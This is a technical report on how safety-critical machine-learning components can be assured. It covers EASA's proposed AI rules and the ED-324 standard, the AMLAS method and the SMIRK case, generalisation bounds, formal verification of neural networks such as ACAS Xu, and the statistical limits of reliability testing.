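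In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, partly to meet the EU's AI Act. The proposal contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples. EASA told Halldale that it had deliberately limited how critical the AI systems could be at first, and that safety-related systems could not keep learning in service. Operators would have to monitor performance and introduce retrained models through a controlled change process.

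Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned components contain nothing at assurance levels A or B, the two highest. A failure at level C could still reduce safety margins or add significantly to the crew's workload. EASA also won't lower a component's assurance level just for being part of a larger system. So even EASA, the main regulator behind learning assurance, does not yet accept it for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

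The rules are not final. Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the proposal was awaiting EASA's responses. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the decision for 2027. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, but the AVweb article still described it as a future step. Meanwhile, EASA (2026) has extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3.

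### The joint standard

Manufacturers would prefer one process that both European and American regulators accept, as they have for conventional software. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, and its American counterpart, SAE International, have been writing one since 2019. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The working group's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. The group was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. EUROCAE expects the supporting documents, including one on use cases, in mid-2027.

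The first edition will cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. Developers must still analyse the hazards of the whole system first, and they cannot use the standard if that analysis calls for level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group, which includes regulators, has not agreed on initial guidance for those levels.

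The slides also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is reasonable only if the hazard analysis has set the right thresholds. A model that meets a 99% threshold could be unsafe in a system that needs 99.99%.

### Similar methods in other industries

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, known as AMLAS (Hawkins, Paterson, Picardi and colleagues, 2021), describes a cross-industry method developed by engineers at the University of York. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. The stages closely resemble EASA's steps, but at each one developers also fill in a template for part of the safety argument. By the end they have a safety case for the learned component, with claims linked to evidence. Under AMLAS, developers choose and justify the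 performance targets themselves.

For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in 2024. It covers the life of an AI component from requirements and data to monitoring on the road, and calls for an assurance argument. It works alongside two existing road standards: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate. These design hazards matter a great deal for learned components, because a perception model can miss a pedestrian even when no part of the car has broken.

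### SMIRK, a complete published case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge these methods. An exception is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson, Socha and colleagues (2023) built it to try out AMLAS. They published the software and the whole safety case for its learned component, which they describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

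SMIRK uses a radar and a camera. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second model, which the developers call a safety cage, rejects detections that do not resemble the training data. The car brakes if a detection passes both checks.

The operating domain is deliberately small. One pedestrian crosses a straight rural road in clear daylight, and the car travels at up to 70 km/h. At that speed it covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80 metres used in most of the requirements for the camera model:

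- It identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces no more than one false detection per 1,000 images.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian in no more than one image.
- It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It processes at least ten images a second.

The fourth requirement is much stricter than the first. Suppose a model misses a pedestrian in 7% of images, and the misses are independent. The chance of at most one miss in five images is 0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴, or about 95.8%. To reach 99%, the model could miss no more than about 3.3% of images. Assuming independence also favors the model, because images taken a tenth of a second apart look almost the same. If the model always missed either all five images or none, it would fail on 7% of sequences.

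Borg and colleagues tested the trained model on simulated images and broke down the results by groups such as children and more distant pedestrians. They also tested the whole braking system in simulated scenarios. They judged this evidence enough to call the component safe in its small domain. They did not claim that SMIRK would be safe in a real car, where it would have to handle rain, darkness, curves and crowds.

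The case gives readers much more to examine than a single accuracy score would, because they can trace a requirement to the data and tests behind it and dispute a particular step. They might dispute the 93% target, for instance. Borg and colleagues took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it was workable for SMIRK. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries on the road. A team could follow every stage of AMLAS correctly and still set the target too low.

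### What generalisation bounds can promise

The process would support a reliability claim more directly if developers could calculate a failure rate from training. Learning theory, the mathematics of how well models perform on new data, seems to offer a way to do this. A simple bound shows how the approach works and where it fails.

Assume that training and operational examples come independently from the same source. For any one model chosen in advance, the chance that its error rate on n examples is at least ε lower than its true error rate is no more than e^(−2nε²). A training algorithm, however, picks its model after seeing the examples, so it may pick one that looks good by luck. If it could have picked any of M models, the chance that at least one of them looks that much too good is at most M times as large. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with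 probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^(32,000,000) possible versions, so ln M is about 22.2 million. With 100,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the square root is about 10.5, which means the true error rate is at most 1,050 percentage points above the training error. This is true but useless, since no error rate can exceed 100%. The developers would need about 111 billion examples to bring the bound on the gap down to one percentage point.

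The bound is tighter for smaller models. For a model with 100 weights of 8 bits each, the same 100,000 examples give a gap of about 5.3 percentage points. If that model made no errors on the training examples, a tighter version of the bound would limit its true error rate to about 0.56%.

The simple bound is so loose for large networks because it covers every possible setting of the weights, including settings that training would almost never produce. Researchers have found better bounds by accounting for the weights that training actually produces. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) reports a guaranteed maximum error rate of about 16% for a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, compared with a measured rate of about 3%. This was a real advance, but a guarantee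 of 16% would not meet even SIL 1, which requires a rate below 10%.

A separate test set gives a much better limit. If the developers choose the model before they look at the test results, M is 1, so ln M is zero. With 10,000 test examples, the gap at 95% confidence is about 1.2 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that developers typically meet EASA's objective with both extensive testing and theory. For a large network, nearly all the useful numerical evidence is likely to come from the testing. Both kinds of limit depend on operational data resembling the sample. They also apply to the average error rate, so a model could satisfy them and still fail on most snowy runways.

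### Whether the process prevents failures

Direct evidence that learning assurance reduces failures would require a comparison. Several teams could build models for the same task, some with the full process and some without, and an independent group could count the failures on data that none of the teams had seen. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for learning assurance or AMLAS, and SMIRK is a single system with no comparison system.

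Service records cannot yet supply the missing evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, and Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun warnings as a likely first use. Such systems would need years in service before anyone could compare their failure rates.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with Collins Aerospace on what evidence would show that a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots met the existing rules. Collins described the network and its operating domain, the data and training, and the test results. The agreement is a precedent for a regulator accepting this kind of evidence, but a small one, because the function is at level D, the lowest level with any effect on safety, and the pilot makes the decision. The network also replaces a slower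 conventional algorithm, so engineers can specify what it should recommend, which they cannot do for a model that recognises runways.

The FAA has doubts about the joint standard because the standard concentrates on the development process rather than the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model's properties, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and its behaviour outside the operating domain, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The two approaches overlap, since learning assurance also requires developers to produce test results, but they differ on how much a good process should count when those results leave room for doubt.

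Developers also have a lot of freedom in how they meet EASA's objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have not yet issued guidelines on which tools and methods to use. Two companies could both follow the process but do very different amounts of work, which would make it harder to establish what the process achieves, even with good failure data.

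Defenders can reply that they never meant process evidence to stand alone. EASA combines learning assurance with human factors and measures to reduce the remaining risk, and it asks for additional safety measures when engineers cannot fully explain a model. ONR likewise treats production excellence as one of two legs. This fairly answers anyone who expects the process to produce a failure rate. But it does not show how much of the safety claim process evidence can support, and ONR requires both legs to be sound.

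Process records do help an inspector decide how far to trust a test result. Suppose a company reports that its model failed on 0.5% of 10,000 test images. If it chose the model before the test, the bound puts the true error rate below about 1.7%. If it trained 100 versions and reported the one with the best test score, M is 100 and the limit rises to about 2.4%. If it also used the test images to improve the model, neither limit holds. The reported score is the same in all three cases, so an inspector would need the development records to tell them apart.

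## The view that mathematical proof can support the claim

Tests and development records, however thorough, do not show what a model will do with an input that nobody tried. People who hold the third view want to cover the untried inputs with mathematical proof. Once training stops, a neural network is a fixed formula, so a program called a verifier can sometimes prove a statement about every input in a region.

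The statement resembles Goodloe's definition of a correct program, with a condition on the input and a required result. For a network N, a region R of inputs and a property P, the verifier tries to prove that

N(x) satisfies P, for every x in R.

Most verifiers search the region R for an input that violates the property P. If a verifier finds one, engineers can run this counterexample through the network and study it. If it proves that no such input exists, P holds throughout R. The search may also run out of time before establishing whether P holds.

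### A proof about two neurons

Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 1 and computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The activation function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6.

The method that needs the least computation is to work out the range of each part separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the second ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. This gives an upper bound on y of 1 − 0 = 1, which is too high for the proof. The bound is correct but loose, because the first ReLU is 1 only when x is 1 and the second is 0 only when x is 0.5 or less, so the two cannot happen together.

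Splitting the problem at x = 0.5 removes the looseness. Below 0.5 the second ReLU is off, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5 both ReLUs are on, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. In both cases y is at most 0.5, so the property holds for every x in the range.

*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) calls methods like the first one incomplete. If an incomplete method reports that it has proved a property, the property holds, but the method may fail to prove other properties that also hold. Complete methods, such as splitting into cases, give a definite answer if they have enough time.

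Proving that a neural network is safe may take a great deal of computing time. Each neuron whose input can be positive or negative doubles the possible number of cases, the same growth that makes full branch coverage intractable. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the whole difficulty to the activation functions, since the rest of a network is linear arithmetic that standard programs solve easily. A cleverer method can skip most cases, but probably not for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

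### ACAS Xu

The same paper contains the best-known proofs about a safety-related network. They concern ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that Goodloe used as an example of a task with a precise specification. Its developers had stored the best advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft computers. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

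The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and takes five numbers as input: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks accept any value within a continuous range, so they could still make errors on values between those simulated.

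Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex on the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each neuron as separate unknowns and allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Often, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was enough to settle the rest.

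They checked ten properties, some on many of the networks and some on only one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, 4 ran out of time | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
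| Intruder close ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |
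| Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| Intruder far away, after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in proofs, 36 found counterexamples and five gave no answer. The finished checks took about ten days of computing. General-purpose solvers would have done much worse. On eight simpler questions, Reluplex answered each in at most 93 seconds, while the best of five other solvers answered only three within four hours.

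The counterexamples led to two different decisions. In one network, the verifier found an input for which the advice disagreed with the lookup table. Signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network. The engineers left the 35 networks that violated the second property unchanged, because they decided it was acceptable that the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. They may well be right, but that means the property was wrong rather than the networks. An assessor would want to know why the engineers changed their minds after seeing the result.

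The proved properties are also narrower than they sound. In the third, the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. Unless they are at different heights, they will meet in less than a second, and in that time the strongest turn changes the heading by less than three degrees. Proving that the networks never report "clear of conflict" here is useful because it rules out a gross error, but a system that avoids collisions must have acted much earlier.

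None of the ten properties requires that an aircraft following the advice miss the intruder, and Katz and colleagues left that question for later work. That question is harder because each advisory changes the flight path, which changes the next input to the network. Bak and Tran examined it in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). Even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the prototype's advice led to a collision. This does not contradict any of the 130 proofs, because meeting the proven requirements does not guarantee collision avoidance.

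### Proofs about the security of a power grid

Grid operators try to run the grid so that it survives the loss of any single line, a rule known as N-1 security. To check this, they normally calculate the power flows for each possible loss, which takes time when there are many operating points to screen. Once trained, a neural network can label an operating point "safe" or "unsafe" much faster. On a test grid with 14 buses (the points where lines, generators and users connect), the full calculation took 0.22 seconds per operating point and the network took 0.00007 seconds.

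Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, present what they believe were the first formal guarantees for such networks. They turned each network into a problem for a standard optimisation program. For a ReLU neuron with input a and output b, they add a switch r that can only be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

b ≥ 0, b ≥ a, b ≤ U·r, b ≤ a − L·(1 − r).

Here L and U are the lowest and highest possible values of a. If r is 0, the first and third conditions force b to be 0, so the neuron is off. If r is 1, the second and fourth force b to equal a, so it is on. The optimisation program can then search through the switch settings for the nearest operating point at which the network's label changes. This proves that every closer point has the same label, rather than checking only a sample of them.

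The time a proof took also depended on the number of connections between neurons. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis retrained some networks with 80% of their weights set to zero, which removes those connections from the analysis. On a nine-bus grid, this cut the time for one proof from 473 seconds to about two, while accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 97.8%. On a 162-bus grid, the program had not finished a proof for the original 400-neuron network after 50 minutes, but it took 22 seconds for the thinned network, which was also slightly more accurate. Engineers who expect to need a proof therefore have good reason to plan for it before training.

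The proofs also exposed errors. On the nine-bus grid, the thinned network labelled every operating point "safe" as long as no input rose above 32.7% of its range, but the true limit was about 31.7%. On the 162-bus grid, no operating point is safe until at least one generator or wind farm reaches 66.2% of its range, but the network labelled some points "safe" from 65.2%. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis considered this close enough to indicate satisfactory performance. That may be true for a tool that screens cases for further study, but on both grids the network labelled at least some unsafe points "safe".

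A conventional calculation gives the right answer for any operating point, so the researchers could use it to recognise these errors and to repair a network. When they added 1,152 counterexamples to the training data for the nine-bus grid, accuracy on unseen data rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. If the network's input were camera images, people would have to label each counterexample.

A more realistic version of the 162-bus problem, with varying voltages and uncertain demand, was much harder to learn. The network was right on 90.5% of test points and labelled 609 of 13,944 unsafe points "safe". Changing the inputs by 0.1% produced wrong answers for a further 4.2% of test points. All the data came from simulations, and a national grid can have thousands of buses. The work shows that engineers can obtain proofs about this kind of network, and that a proof may reveal that the network is not good enough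 to use.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A tool that gives a false proof can therefore avoid the penalty if no other tool finds a counterexample.

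Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked 13 tools, compared with seven in the edition that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both times. It combines splitting with a better way of calculating bounds, and the two-neuron network shows why this helps. Simple ranges gave a bound of 1 because they lost track of x. However, ReLU(z) is never less than z, so

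y = x − ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

This proves the property without splitting anything. ReLU(z) is also never less than zero, but using that bound instead gives only y ≤ x, and so the same useless bound of 1. α,β-CROWN uses such a straight-line bound for each neuron, adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible, and splits neurons into cases only where these bounds can't prove the property. Graphics processors can do these calculations for many cases at once.

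ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks. Others include image classifiers and a vision transformer, an image model related to today's language models. The 2025 competition also had a benchmark based on calculating power flows. Tools get at most six hours for a whole benchmark, for example 100 questions of 3.6 minutes each. The organisers score each benchmark relative to the best tool, so a tool can rank highly without answering most of the questions. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the 2017 method to convolutional networks, which developers often use for images.

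Network size still seriously limits what can be proved. According to Dolcetti and colleagues, the competition's networks have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. They add that most research covers simple network designs. The size of the input region matters too. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe that robustness verifiers can handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of inputs that may change. A proof about a large image classifier may allow only a few pixels to vary, so an assessor has to check the input region as well as the network.

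Some developers accept a weaker guarantee so that they can analyze larger networks. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, includes a statistical method that scales better to large networks but provides only a probabilistic guarantee.

### From robustness to correctness

Many of these proofs concern only local robustness, which a network can have even around an input that it gets wrong. Robustness is also undesirable at the point where the grid stops being safe, because a network that separates safe operating points from unsafe ones should change its answer there. When Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found a small change that altered a label, they had to calculate whether the new label was right. Without an independent source of right answers, an engineer cannot tell whether a changed label is an error or a correct response to crossing the safety boundary.

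Robustness proofs also cover very little of the input space. For over 99% of the 3,000 test points in the simpler 162-bus problem, no change of up to 1% in the inputs could alter the label. The network has 17 inputs, so a region that extends 1% in each direction fills at most 0.02¹⁷ of the space. All 3,000 regions together fill less than one part in 10²⁴. A real grid would never operate in most of the remaining space, but it would certainly operate at some points outside these regions, where the robustness proofs do not apply.

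Properties like those of ACAS Xu cover larger regions, but engineers must be able to describe the region in numbers. They can easily do this for a distance, such as "between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away", but nobody can write inequalities on pixel values that hold for every picture of a pedestrian and for no other picture. This is the missing specification that the sceptics point to. An engineer can prove that brightening one photograph by up to 2% does not stop a network from finding the pedestrian in it, but this falls far short of proving that the network finds pedestrians in general.

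Dolcetti and colleagues describe a possible way around this. Developers train a second network to generate a plausible camera image for any given situation, such as an aircraft's position relative to a runway. A verifier can then analyse both networks together and prove a property for a whole range of positions. The proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so if that network never produces wet tarmac or low sun, the proof does not apply to those conditions. The safety claim therefore still depends on whether the generated images resemble reality, as it would with test data.

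Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing work cannot achieve provable guarantees for learned components in safety-critical systems. They attribute this to missing specifications and the size of the models. They add that failures of learned models are too easy to find for anyone to believe that a model is perfect, and they propose guarantees about how often a model fails instead. Their conclusion about provable guarantees is too strong for ACAS Xu, where engineers proved useful statements about entire ranges of inputs, but it fits camera-based tasks well.

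### Real numbers and computer numbers

A proof can also fail in practice because computer arithmetic is inexact. Mathematicians reason about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but computers usually store floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because there is no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. Two computers running the same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs if they add the numbers in a different order.

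Rounding error affects the verifier as well as the network. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated rounding error at regular intervals and restarted from the original equations if it grew too large. These precautions increase confidence but, as they acknowledge, do not guarantee that the results are sound, so the 130 proofs are, strictly speaking, very strong evidence rather than proofs.

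The competition had the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a tiny amount, to allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that the judges could therefore, in principle, accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it. Since 2026, a counterexample has counted as a refutation only if it exactly meets the original conditions when the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. They concede that a case very close to a limit could still come out differently on another computer.

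Engineers can deal with most of this by leaving a margin. In the two-neuron example, y never exceeds 0.5 and the requirement allows up to 0.6. If they can show that rounding changes the output by less than 0.1 on the aircraft's computer, the requirement still holds. Some verifiers, such as the French tool PyRAT, include rounding in their bounds. A developer who stores the weights less precisely for the installed computer has still created a slightly different network, and needs either a new proof or a limit on the difference.

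### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers of powerful AI systems to give quantitative guarantees about a system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right.

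For a system that controls a grid, the world model could consist of the equations for power flow and limits on how fast demand and wind can change. The specification could be that no line becomes overloaded, even after another line is lost. The verifier would have to prove that the grid meets this specification under the controller's actions. If the world model includes chance, the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, which is closer to what a safety case needs than a statement about labels.

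The proposal would address the main weakness of the ACAS Xu proofs, because its proofs would cover statements about the world, such as "the aircraft do not collide". It would also reduce the need to trust the AI, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A powerful but poorly understood model could write the proof, and a small, well-tested program could check it. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will help build the world models too, but a proof checker cannot verify that a world model is accurate, so people would still have to test the models against reality.

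Andrew Dickson's main criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs are about symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology do not come with a complete set of symbolic rules. At best, he expects proofs to give guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. For the threats that worry people most, such as an AI that helps to design a dangerous virus, he argues that nobody can model the human body well enough to prove that a given molecule is harmless. A proof about a physical system also needs accurate data on its starting state, which may be impossible to collect. Because equipment wears out and people can tamper with it, somebody would have to keep inspecting it to check that the proof still applied.

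These objections are stronger for some systems than for others. Engineers understand the physics of a power grid very well, and they can allow for measurement error by proving a property for every state consistent with the readings. Here Dickson's argument mostly limits how much the proof covers. The proof does not cover a relay wired backwards or a cyberattack that falsifies the readings, unless someone included them in the model. For a hospital system that recommends treatments, the world model would have to include the patient, and the objection looks close to decisive.

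Recent work supports Dickson's view that much remains to be done. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and listed large models and limited real-world validation among the persistent gaps. Dolcetti and colleagues find that few methods verify a whole system, including how data reach the model and how components interact. Progress on the tools has been more encouraging. For example, a new version of VNN-COMP's language for writing properties, released in 2026, can describe several networks at once and nonlinear relations. Engineers would need both features to verify a learned controller together with a learned model of its surroundings.

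An operator can still use a more modest proof in a safety case today. For example, a verifier might prove that a small network never recommends a setting above a line's limit, provided that demand and generation stay within stated ranges. The operator would support those ranges separately with measurements. The operator would also need a plan for when demand leaves those ranges, such as a verified conventional controller that takes over.

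## The view that statistics from tests and service can support the claim

People who hold the fourth view think an operator who cannot prove that a model is correct can still measure how often it fails. They would run the finished component many times under realistic conditions and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. They need to be able to recognise a failure, but they do not need to trace requirements to weights or understand how the model works. The same calculation applies to a conventional trip program and to a neural network.

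### How many tests without a failure

Suppose a component fails with probability p each time it is called upon. The chance that it gets through n independent demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). An assessor who wants to exclude a failure probability of p or worse chooses n so large that a component this bad would have at most a small chance α of a clean run. Setting e^(−pn) equal to α gives

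n = ln(1/α) / p.

The confidence is 1 − α, so at 95% confidence α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3. The number of demands is therefore about 3 divided by the failure probability.

| Failure probability to exclude | Clean demands at 95% | Clean demands at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

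The 46,000 tests in the third row is ONR's figure for a reactor protection system. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years.

"95% confidence" here means that a component at the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the component has a 95% probability of being good enough. Good components can also fail the test. To have a 95% chance of completing 30,000 demands without a failure, a component must fail no more than about once in 585,000 demands, a failure rate some 58 times lower than the one the test supports.

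A test can continue after a failure. To exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs about 47,400 demands in total if there is one failure, and about 63,000 if there are two. But the assessor has to set the rule for continuing in advance. If a team restarts the count after each failure, a component that fails once in 10,000 demands has more than a 50% chance of producing a clean run of 30,000 within 14 attempts.

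### What the formula assumes

The demands must be independent. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 30,000 images in 50 minutes, but a model that handles one image correctly will usually handle the next one too, so the number of independent demands is far smaller. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated that when an assessor was unsure about independence, confidence grew at first as clean results accumulated, then fell back towards zero. It fell because an unreliable system would also produce a very long clean run during a long stretch of easy conditions. However, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that in a model of this kind, confidence could approach certainty once the tests included some failures, presumably because these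 show that the tests were not all drawn from one easy stretch.

The test demands must also occur as often as they will in service. Bensalem and colleagues express this in a formula. If O(x) is the probability that the next input in service is x, then

probability of failure on demand = the sum of O(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong.

The frequencies O(x), which make up the operational profile, matter as much as the model's errors, as the leak detector's trouble with slow leaks showed. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adds that nobody can measure a probability without knowing the full range of possible outcomes. Engineers can come close to knowing that range for a pressure sensor but not for a city street, so the paper concludes that qualitative arguments must accompany the numbers.

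The component must stay the same throughout, since a retrained model is a new component.

Finally, the statistics include only the failures that somebody notices. Salako and Muhammad discuss a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, engineers can check from the recordings whether it was safe. If it intervenes by braking and no accident follows, they cannot tell directly whether the braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in a simulator, and the answer depends on how well the simulator represents other drivers.

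### The limits from 1993

Two 1993 papers on conventional software showed how far testing falls short of demonstrating the reliability that the most critical systems need. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

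Extrapolating from the improvement that testers see as they remove bugs may not save enough time to make testing practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 repairs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

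They also considered running three separately written versions of a program and taking a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. This figure is not valid if the failures are not independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than independence would predict, but a tester who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see it happen.

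Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no earlier knowledge should expect after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of completing another 1,000 without failure, but only about one chance in 1,000 of completing another million. It would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of completing a billion more.

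They applied similar reasoning to the development process. If a method has produced n products and all of them met their reliability target, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. This makes it hard to base a high claim on the development process alone, and learning assurance does not yet have even ten such products.

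The 1993 arguments apply to conventional software as well as learned components, but regulators already accept critical aircraft software on its design evidence. Learned components lack that evidence, and the arguments mean that statistics cannot replace it, at least for the highest targets.

Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target, but one that receives a single input a month would need only 16 days. They warned that each test of such a slow system usually takes longer, and that somebody must also check whether each answer is right. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure software reliability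 meaningfully in at least one case, though probably not in all. Standards are unlikely to require this measurement because it is not always practical. Ashmore worried that a developer who only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk.

### Driverless cars

Cars suit the statistical approach because they cover many miles and the crash rate of human drivers is already known. In *Driving to safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how many miles a driverless car would need to drive to demonstrate its safety. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) give the figures in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, a company would need to drive them 3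 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. This would take a thousand cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, five and a half years.

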